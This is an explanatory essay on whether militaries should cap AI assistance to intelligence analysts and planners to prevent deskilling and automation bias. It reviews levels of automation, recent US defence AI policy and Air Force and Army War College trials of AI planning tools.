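# Should AI Assistance to Military Analysts Be Capped to Protect Their Judgment?

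## What would it mean to cap AI assistance for military analysts?

Military intelligence analysts and planning staffs increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming data, point out possible targets and draft reports and plans. A cap on this assistance limits which staff may use the AI, when, or for which tasks, even when the tool works and would be useful at that moment. This differs from withdrawing a tool because it is inaccurate, insecure or unlawful, which is ordinary quality control.

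The opposite approach is a maximising policy, which gives staff as much AI help as is available and lawful, on the view that more help leads to better decisions. American policy currently leans that way. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, was writing a framework to speed up their use of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026).

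### What analysts and planners do

An intelligence analyst uses satellite pictures, intercepted messages, agents' reports and public sources to tell a commander or official what is probably happening, what may happen next and how sure anyone can be. A planning staff works out several ways to achieve the commander's aim, called courses of action, tests each against what the enemy might do, and presents them to the commander to choose from. Neither group makes the final decision, but both strongly influence it, because commanders rarely choose a plan that nobody has drawn up or respond to a threat that nobody has reported.

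A cap is supposed to protect analysts' judgment, meaning their ability to weigh evidence, compare explanations, state confidence and reach a defensible conclusion without being told the answer. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually cited as Intelligence Community Directive 203, officially defines good analysis for US intelligence agencies. The first version dates from 2007, and the director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* page. The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine rules of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods.

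Several of the directive's nine standards come close to defining judgment. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and conclusions, assess rival explanations, and name the signs that would change their minds. They must also express uncertainty in fixed terms, such as "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent. Confidence refers to the basis for a judgment rather than the likelihood of the event, and the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst can think an attack very likely and still have low confidence because there is little evidence.

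Either side of the argument over caps can appeal to this document. Software plainly helps analysts produce timely work and get through all the sources. But their duty to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning is harder to meet when the reasoning came from a machine's draft.

Much of the thinking behind such standards goes back to Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who led the CIA's work on national estimates in the 1950s and 1960s. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) recounts his view that mental bias was so ingrained that analysts had to struggle against it continuously. He taught them to spell out their working assumptions and attack them, and to be especially careful when a whole team agreed. He also thought the human analyst would always remain "the intelligence device supreme". In 1962 his office failed to foresee that the Soviet Union would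 put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kent remained convinced that well-informed people had applied his methods diligently and got the wrong answer. Good judgment can therefore still lead to a wrong answer, which makes it hard to measure.

Richards Heuer, the other standard authority, drew on experimental psychology in articles he wrote inside the CIA between 1978 and 1986. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects them and explains how people form judgments from incomplete and ambiguous information. The opening chapter, *Thinking About Thinking* (CIA, 1999), compares analysis to carpentry or driving. People can teach it, but "analysts learn by doing", and some of the agency's best analysts became good after failing early in their careers. This supports having novices do the work themselves. But a later chapter likens cognitive biases, the predictable errors that come from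 mental shortcuts, to optical illusions, which persist even when people know about them. Heuer concluded that analysts needed better tools as well as better training, so his work gives little support to leaving them unaided.

### Automation by stages, and the quarrel over "teams"

A decision-support system is software that sorts information, makes predictions or recommends options while a person keeps the decision. Human-autonomy teaming is a broader term for organising work so that people and partly autonomous software or machines pursue a task together, each with its own role. A pilot flying alongside drones is one example, and the Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) argues that the term should also cover software with no physical form. One of its examples is Project Maven, a US system that detects, tags and traces objects in imagery so that analysts can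 choose where to look first. Another is the use of language models by planners at a Marine Corps school to refine their courses of action in war games.

"Using AI" can mean very different amounts of help at very different points. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Within each function automation can run from none to complete. For choosing and acting, the usual scale has ten levels, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank first set out in 1978:

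1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only when its own program calls for that.
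10. It acts with no reference to the person at all.

The 2000 paper is useful because it sets the level of automation separately for each function. A headquarters might let software gather and sort nearly everything, accept a short list of options from it, and leave the acting entirely to people. For analysts, the analysis function matters most because that is where they use their judgment. A rule that "a human always decides" keeps the decision with people but does not limit how much of the analysis software does. If software has already labelled a vehicle a truck, the commander still chooses what to do, but on the assumption that it is a truck.

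People who accept this scheme still disagree over whether software belongs in a "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the word misleads users about what the machine can do. He prefers terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the person is in control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* reports his objection and rejects it. Its committee argues that team members need not be human, since armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals. It defines a team by interdependence. A soldier relies on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but these don't coordinate with anyone, whereas an AI system may have to. The committee wants humans in charge, and says that calling something a teammate does not give it equal authority. It acknowledges that present systems fall well short of being good teammates, and defends the word largely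 as a goal for designers.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, extends the animal comparison. He proposes that people who work with opaque military AI think of themselves as "handlers", who are responsible for an animal and must learn to read its behaviour. He treats this as a starting point and expects people eventually to work with such systems as collaborators.

The dispute over whether the software is a tool or a teammate leaves the question of caps largely open. Someone who sees it as a tool can still ask whether analysts should sometimes work without it. Someone who sees it as a teammate has to consider that one reason the committee favors teams is that members back each other up. An analyst who cannot do the software's share of the work, even slowly and badly, can't provide much backup.

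### Errors of reliance and loss of skill

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. A targeting officer might accept the label "rocket launcher" on a farm vehicle, or a watch officer might overlook a tank column because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own view. A logistics planner might reject a sound fuel forecast because the same program gave him a bad one last month. Calibrated reliance means trusting a system as much as its accuracy on the task warrants. An analyst might accept the software's count of ships in an open harbour but recount by eye where the hulls lie under camouflage netting.

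Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse, or the failure to acquire it because a machine does the work. Examples are a veteran who can no longer read a radar image unaided and a recruit who never learned to because he has only ever confirmed software labels. Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to a tool, as when a staff officer has a chatbot summarise forty patrol reports instead of reading them herself.

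### Kinds of cap

A commander who wanted to limit AI help could draw the line in at least six places, and could combine them.

- By task. Staff may use AI to translate intercepts, say, but not to estimate what an enemy commander intends.
- By stage of the work. Software gathers and sorts, and people do the analysis and the choosing. This follows the four functions, and it allows a great deal of automation early on.
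- By order. The analyst records a judgment first and only then sees the machine's. Nothing is withheld for good, only for some minutes. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, list this question of who goes first among the basic choices in designing any joint decision system.
- By time. A unit works without AI for one shift a week, or for part of an exercise. This is the natural rehearsal for degraded conditions, meaning operations in which an enemy or an accident has cut off, jammed or corrupted the networks, the data or the AI itself.
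- By career stage. Trainees do the work by hand until they pass a test, and experienced analysts get the full set of tools. Heuer's remark about learning by doing is the obvious argument for it.
- By stakes. The limit applies where an error could kill people or start a war, and routine work goes uncapped. The trouble is that high-stakes work is also where good help is worth most.

Some kinds of cap are much more burdensome than others. A cap on when analysts may consult the AI adds minutes to each case, while a cap on which tasks it may assist with gives up its help on the excluded tasks entirely. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of these caps preserves analysts' judgment.

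All six are ceilings on machine help, which are easy to confuse with the more familiar floors on human involvement. Floors include the US Defense Department's 2012 requirement that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and any demand for a "human in the loop". A unit can satisfy a floor without limiting AI at all, by letting the software do everything and having a captain press "approve". Nor does a ceiling guarantee human judgment, since banning AI drafts does not ensure that anyone thinks hard about the report. In a 2020 paper hosted by STS Roundtable, Shneiderman criticises the ten-level scale for assuming that more automation must mean less human control. If he is right, a force could have plenty of both, and a ceiling would need some justification beyond keeping people in charge.

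Requiring a minimum level of human control can justify a cap on AI assistance, depending on how demanding the minimum is. Wilson and colleagues complain that a typical definition of "human in the loop" requires only human input at some level, which they consider practically meaningless. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies summarise, set a much higher standard. It held that people have meaningful control only if they are free to choose, can affect the system, have time to step in, understand the situation well enough, and can predict what the system will do. The last two are skills. If they fade without practice, a force may need to cap AI assistance to keep human control from becoming a formality.

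### One shift under two policies

An imagery analyst might have 600 new satellite pictures of an enemy region to review in an eight-hour shift. These figures are invented to illustrate how an analyst spends the time.

Under a maximising policy, the software first scans all 600 pictures, flags 80, and draws a labelled box around each object of interest. The analyst spends four minutes on each flagged picture, 320 minutes in all, and nobody looks at the other 520 pictures. The software also drafts eight reports, which she checks in her remaining 160 minutes, at twenty minutes each. One picture shows a missile launcher under a tarpaulin. The software has labelled it "cargo truck, 0.91" and drafted a report that the enemy is likely to be resupplying an airfield. She may well catch the error, but to do so she has to find a fault in a finished and plausible account. The 0.91 doesn't help her, because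 it scores how well the image fits the label, not how probable a resupply operation is or how good the evidence is.

Now suppose the unit caps AI help by order and by task. At the start of the shift, a supervisor gives the analyst twenty unlabelled pictures, ten that the software flagged and ten that it did not, without saying which are which. She spends six minutes on each, writing down what she sees, how likely it is, and what else it could be. She then spends another twenty minutes comparing her answers with the software's labels. A second analyst looks at any picture on which she and the software disagree. For the rest of the shift she works through flagged pictures as usual, and gets to 45 of them. She also writes four reports herself, at forty minutes each, and the software checks them for missed sources and weak arguments. REASON, a US intelligence research programme announced in 2023,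 aimed to build reviewing software of this kind, according to the Atlantic Council.

Under this cap, the shift produces four reports instead of eight and leaves 25 flagged pictures for the next shift. If the supervisor picks at random, there is only a one-in-eight chance that the launcher is among the unlabelled pictures, and the ten unflagged pictures examined are under two percent of the 520. The cap is therefore unlikely to catch tonight's errors unless the supervisor chooses pictures of the sites that matter most. It does provide regular practice at reading images without labels. It also gives the unit its own running estimate of how often the software misses things, since thirty such shifts yield 300 independently examined pictures that the software had not flagged.

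### The two positions

The case for maximising AI assistance begins with the volume of data. By 2023 the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, according to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. No plausible number of analysts can look at all of that. AI cuts days of sorting to hours. It can also test many rival explanations, which analysts are supposed to do but often lack time for, so it may strengthen the habits that Kent and Heuer wanted. Unaided analysts are slow and biased, and knowing about a bias does not cure it. A cap therefore means knowingly accepting worse intelligence today, and perhaps losing lives, for a benefit that may never arrive. It also gives an advantage to any adversary that has no cap. If skills do need upkeep, analysts can get it from exercises and simulators without losing a working tool in the middle of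 an operation.

Those who favour caps reply that a human check is only as good as the human's ability to disagree. Someone who could not have reached a conclusion alone can hardly test it before approving it, and when thousands of analysts rely on the same few systems, their agreement is no longer evidence that they are right. Kent's worry about the team that agrees at once then applies to a whole army. Loss of skill would also be hard to notice, because output stays high as long as the software works. The shortfall appears when the enemy jams the network or feeds it false data, which is the worst time to start retraining. A force also cannot count on its members to hold back voluntarily, because every shift supervisor gains by using all the help available tonight, while the harm falls months later on some other unit. Restraint therefore has to come from a rule. Supporters of caps welcome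 exercises, but they argue that a busy headquarters tends to cut them first and that a few days of drill a year are a poor substitute for regularly doing the work unaided.

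## What do military policies say about how much AI help to use?

American policy requires the armed forces to use more AI and to keep a person responsible for the use of force. It gives much less guidance on how analysts and planners should stay skilled enough to check the software. Supporters of caps argue that restraint has to come from a rule, but no public order specifies when analysts and planners should work without AI.

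### The order to adopt

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He directed every part of the department to become "AI-first" and set up seven "pace-setting projects". The two most relevant here are Agent Network and GenAI.mil. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

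The incentives in the strategy probably matter more than the slogan. Hegseth told officials to track how quickly they field AI and how much people use it, and to base future funding mainly on usage and "mission impact". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Measuring mission impact could in principle reveal bad analysis, but usage is far easier to count, and a unit that switched its tools off for one shift a week would appear to be falling behind.

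Under one instruction directly relevant to caps, exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems go to the Pentagon's cost office, which may adjust their funding. The wording still allows an exercise in which staff use AI one day and work without it the next. But both sides of the debate over caps rely on exercises to maintain skills, and an exercise built around working without AI could now lose funding.

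Hegseth also wants suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Newer models should make fewer errors, but they may also make different ones, so an analyst who has spent months learning where the old model tends to fail would have to start learning again. Analysts need that knowledge to judge when to rely on a model, and the strategy sets aside no time for them to acquire it.

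The strategy requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", which removes restrictions that suppliers place on military customers. A commander could welcome this clause and still cap analysts' use of AI, for example by making trainees read their images unaided.

President Trump gave similar orders to the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). They must make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The memorandum also plans for degraded conditions by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which personnel depend.

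If the government could guarantee that, one of the best arguments for caps would be much weaker. But it is hard to guarantee, because an enemy can jam a headquarters' network or feed it false data even if a contract stops the supplier from switching off the model. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that China is reportedly training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an opponent's data and striking the infrastructure that holds it.

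American officials who worry about dependence usually mean dependence on a supplier. The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, similarly warned during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic that military users might come to depend too much on a single untrustworthy tool. Buying from several suppliers would solve that problem, but it would not help an analyst who cannot work without AI.

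### Two million users in a week

The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced that GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. In an email to staff, Hegseth called the platform "a giant step toward mass AI adoption". According to Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas, posters went up around the Pentagon, and the message was that Hegseth wanted everybody to start using it.

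GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had 1.5 million by 12 June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026) and over 1.6 million by 23 June (Chief Digital and AI Office, *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil*, 2026). On 1 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* that the platform was adding ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot, and xAI's Grok. Later that month, Graham (2026) reported that more than 2 million people had used the platform in one week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

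The official counts up to June include everyone who had ever used the platform. The September figure counts users in a single week, so it is much better evidence of habitual use. It equals about two-thirds of the three million staff for whom Hegseth intended the platform.

These numbers show that AI has become ordinary in American military offices, but not how many intelligence analysts let it weigh evidence for them. The Pentagon presents GenAI.mil as a way to reduce drudgery, and one of DefenseScoop's examples is a contracting officer in Texas who uses it for paperwork. At launch the tools were cleared only for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, so nobody was permitted to paste an intercepted message into them. That restriction is a security rule, not a cap in the sense used here, and the strategy aims to put models on networks at every level of classification.

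The department offers free training, with sessions "designed to build confidence in using AI". This is a questionable goal without knowing how confident the trainees already are, because someone who refuses to use the software may need more confidence, while someone who already forwards its answers unread needs less. The launch announcement also promised that connecting Gemini to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable", but no search engine can ensure that.

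Trump's June memorandum improves on this by ordering a national security curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. The curriculum is due in early October. It could reduce automation bias, but it is less likely to prevent deskilling, since an analyst can know that chatbots invent facts and still forget how to read a radar image.

The department's top AI officer rejects calls to slow the development of AI. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", he said in September, as Graham reported, making the familiar argument that adversaries will not hold back. But a rule about which analysts use AI, and when, would not slow its development. Whether such a rule would give an adversary any advantage depends on how much good analysis the military would lose because of it.

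### What Agent Network leaves to the staff

The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in it. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said the network keeps human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

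Stanley's assurance concerns the commander's choice. Under Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, the software gathers information, does at least part of the analysis and sets out the options, and the commander chooses. Stanley does not mention the analysts and planners who used to do most of the work between gathering information and choosing.

Army doctrine does not obviously settle how much AI help to use. The manual on planning and operations, ADP 5-0, treats planning as commander driven and staff supported. This principle establishes who is in charge, but planning could satisfy it even if the staff had stopped thinking. If a staff officer glanced at three options from Agent Network and passed them to the commander, who picked one, the commander would still be driving the planning and the officer would still formally be supporting it.

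If the software produces options in seconds but a competent staff needs an hour to check whether they rest on sound evidence, checking uses up nearly all the time saved. The department promises rigorous testing and oversight of the network, which should catch some faults before they reach a headquarters. But it has not published a minimum time for staff to examine an option before a commander acts on it.

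Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, thinks military AI will spread more slowly than Hegseth wants, and points out that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. He finds that today's systems are mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Slow procurement, scattered data and officers who distrust new things therefore limit American forces' use of AI, but any protection these limits give to judgment is accidental. They are also weakest where analysts work, because software is easier to build and distribute than a drone. Steckler sees AI's role in decision support and intelligence analysis already growing.

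### Does the weapons directive cover analysts?

The best-known American rule on human judgment is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the department has never clearly defined "appropriate".

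For the weapons it covers, the directive is fairly strict. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before fielding. Developers must test it against adversaries who adapt. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, and the services must set up training for it.

The directive does not cover most decision support. It does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a program that summarises patrol reports, ranks possible targets or drafts a course of action is not, on an ordinary reading, a weapon. In the earlier example of the missile launcher under a tarpaulin, the directive would cover an autonomous missile that the commander fired in response, but not the software that classified the launcher as a cargo truck.

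*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this line is out of date and that the software kill chain should itself count as a weapon system. That would be a real change, bringing target-nomination software and some of the analysts who use it under the directive. But it would still leave out analysts whose work is far removed from any kill chain, such as one who estimates whether a government will go to war next year. Kent and Heuer wanted to improve the judgment of this kind of analyst.

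The weapons directive also reproduces the department's 2020 AI ethical principles, which apply to AI in general. The first requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing, deploying and using AI. An analyst using a chatbot must therefore use judgment too, but the reviews and tests required for weapons do not apply to the chatbot.

The directive may soon change. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. No new text appears to have become public by early December. Officials could use the annual reviews to extend the rule to decision support or to add requirements on users' skills. But the memorandum requires them to keep the directive consistent with faster adoption.

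The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the yearly defence bill on 10 June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what it involves, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It evidently sees no conflict between requiring human judgment and maximizing use. There is none if people's judgment stays sound however much AI they use, but that is disputed.

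The draft does bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This restricts what a machine may decide but doesn't limit how much it may help an analyst. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand comes closer to capping AI help by task, because it would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, and targeting is staff work. The committee left that ban out of the draft.

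### Warnings without instructions

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to strike. The doctrine tells the force to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV ran Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

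The same doctrine describes an expected shift from current systems, in which a person initiates actions, to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, that is a move from about level five, where the computer waits for approval, to level six or beyond, where it acts unless somebody stops it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is consistent with the doctrine's forecast, since the official was describing current practice.

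Human oversight, the remedy offered in the warning against over-reliance, works only if the overseer can still spot errors. Bloomberg's account mentions no test of whether targeting staff can still do the work without AI, and no requirement that they practice doing so. It does report that several targeting experts hope more automation would help, for instance by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such checks would not require a cap on AI assistance, and they might catch errors that a highly skilled but tired analyst would miss.

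Rules can be much more specific, as they are in software development. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon programmers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must check it for security holes, logical errors and subtle bugs as rigorously as they would check code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function, and teams must record which models they used. The rules don't limit how much AI programmers may use, but they do specify what to check for. An equivalent rule for intelligence would require analysts to treat every AI-drafted paragraph as an unconfirmed report until they had traced it to its sources.

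Outside the United States, the clearest statement is probably the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government launched in 2023 and dozens of other governments have endorsed. Under this non-binding declaration, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This goes further than requiring human judgment, because it identifies one way that judgment can fail. Each state decides how to do the training, and the declaration does not call for using less AI. Britain has made some progress towards making particular people answerable for such commitments. Its Ministry of Defence has senior officers for responsible AI, who reported on their work in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

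A common complaint about these policies is that they demand human judgment without saying how to maintain it. This is largely true of the American ones, though the training orders are a partial exception. None of the public strategies, memoranda and directives sets a general limit on AI help, but secret ones might. Both Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum provide for classified annexes, and an intelligence agency could have undisclosed internal limits. However, it would be odd for a classified annex to restrict AI use that the public policy is meant to speed up.

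### Who is checking on the users?

A force without a cap could find out whether it needs one by periodically testing its analysts without their AI tools, but there is little sign that American forces do this. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found scant evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep its users sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat settings attributed this to haste, saying "maybe that hasn't been put in place". He also doubted that AI companies could provide enough support, and guessed that they had at most one or two people on site helping day-to-day users.

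Admiral Pierre Vandier of France is the most senior officer to raise the problem. As NATO's Supreme Allied Commander for Transformation, he is responsible for preparing the alliance for future wars. He told Defense One that heavier use of AI changes how people use their brains, so they must stay able to critique its output to avoid being fooled by a false presentation of things.

Vandier's warning rests on experience and general reasoning, and he gave no measurements to support it. Using one's brain differently could also be an improvement. He did not propose a cap. His remark is useful because he is in charge of modernising the alliance and has no obvious reason to talk down its new tools.

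The Air Force Research Laboratory contributed to a 2026 paper which found that wide use of language models can make people's reasoning more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Defense One that the models can discourage experienced analysts from making the intuitive leaps that help them spot rare exceptions. Kent's warning about teams that agree applies here too. But the paper is about language models in general and does not track their effects on the department's own two million users.

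Oversight of the AI systems is also inconsistent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project, and published the results on 14 October 2026. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, which date from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The GAO looked at ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

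The division that helps teach the department about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023, according to GAO staffing figures, which don't depend on a sample. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Those three people would be an obvious choice to run a programme of tests taken without AI, but two million people in the department now use AI in a week.

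The longer a force waits to check whether analysts are losing skill, the harder it becomes to tell. It needs a record of how well they worked before the tools arrived, or a comparable group that still works without them. GenAI.mil has been on every desktop since December 2025, and each new class of recruits has less experience of doing the job any other way.

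## Does more AI help produce better military decisions?

In 2025 the US Air Force tested part of the case for maximising AI help in three trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and an Air Force team supplied software for one step of battle management, which means directing aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight. The Air Force compared its results with those of unaided military staff.

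### Three trials in Las Vegas

In DASH 1, held in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers had to decide what could be done about something that had appeared on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked through one scenario unaided, then similar ones with the new tools. Average decision time fell seven-fold, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar level of error.

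Of the three trials, this one is the most relevant to caps because it timed people with and without AI help. The unaided round came first, so some of the gain may be from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster. The Air Force could have removed this doubt by having half the crews use the tools first. The published times are for people and software together, while the counts of solutions and errors are for the software alone.

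In the DASH 2 experiment in July 2025, seven teams built tools to choose the best available weapon for a known target. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, though the department reported that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90 percent.

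Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds checking each one would need two and a half hours per problem, and at 70 percent validity he would have to reject 90 of the 300. Software could rank the solutions so that he read only the top few, but that would leave much of the choice to the software.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the trials, gave a more modest account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's plans were workable. As an example, he described a plan that paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He partly blamed the short preparation time and expected later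 versions to account for such conditions, but thought a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

The most quoted numbers come from DASH 3, held in September 2025. Seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on complete courses of action that combined routes, fuel, timing, risk and supporting aircraft. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reported for the Air Force in January 2026 that the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

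### What lies behind 97 percent against 48

The 97 percent is the score of the best competing tool, while the 48 percent describes typical human performance. Picking the top scorer after the event overstates how good the software is. Suppose each of seven tools produced valid plans 80 percent of the time on average, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The top scorer would probably reach about 90 percent by luck alone. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but a fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew. Henley's account doesn't include the tools' average score or the number of plans the judges scored.

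Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems included an unexplained electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had an hour, under pressure, and worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and weapons data.

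The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. The people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The winning company had prepared the material for its tool beforehand by standardising the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and converting the narrative passages into a form the tool could use. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat that work every time the data changed, and the under-a-minute figure doesn't include it.

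The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers also had to add it by hand, announcing an airfield closure or a delay. General Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 involved weather, so DASH 3 may not have retested one of the software's known weaknesses. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs), but he said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan a force can execute.

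The headline figures are hard to apply to the question of caps, mainly because they compare people with software. A commander deciding whether to limit AI help needs to know how well people plan with it and without it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point. Her crew might have improved the software's drafts or made them worse. The published results don't include a validity score for plans that people and software made together.

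### Language models in theatre planning

The tools in DASH handled narrow tactical problems. The Army War College, which educates senior officers, tried a general-purpose language model on theatre planning, which covers a whole region and months of operations. In May 2025 its staff used Donovan, a product of the company Scale AI, in a week-long classified war game. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, reported three limits:

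- Donovan did not calculate. Asked how long a unit would take to move, it produced a likely-looking answer from its data.
- It could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables less reliable still. The commander of an Army air assault brigade made a similar complaint, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*.
- It lost track of earlier rounds unless someone managed its memory.

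The programme that paid for the licences could not fund further development, so Donovan did not improve.

On 18 July, a team in a Pacific war game had instructions to avoid AI at first, and turned to the AI system Donovan as soon as the rules allowed. The team's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one member still objected that "the machine said it was okay". Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, judged that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in correcting the plan.

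In the other exercise, on 1 July, officers on a strategists' course drafted American policy after a simulated Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they were evidently able to depart from it. But they never considered Taiwan, which was also missing from Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the design of such models prevents them from reasoning about situations without precedent. One omission is weak support for such a broad conclusion, especially since the students missed Taiwan too, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal.

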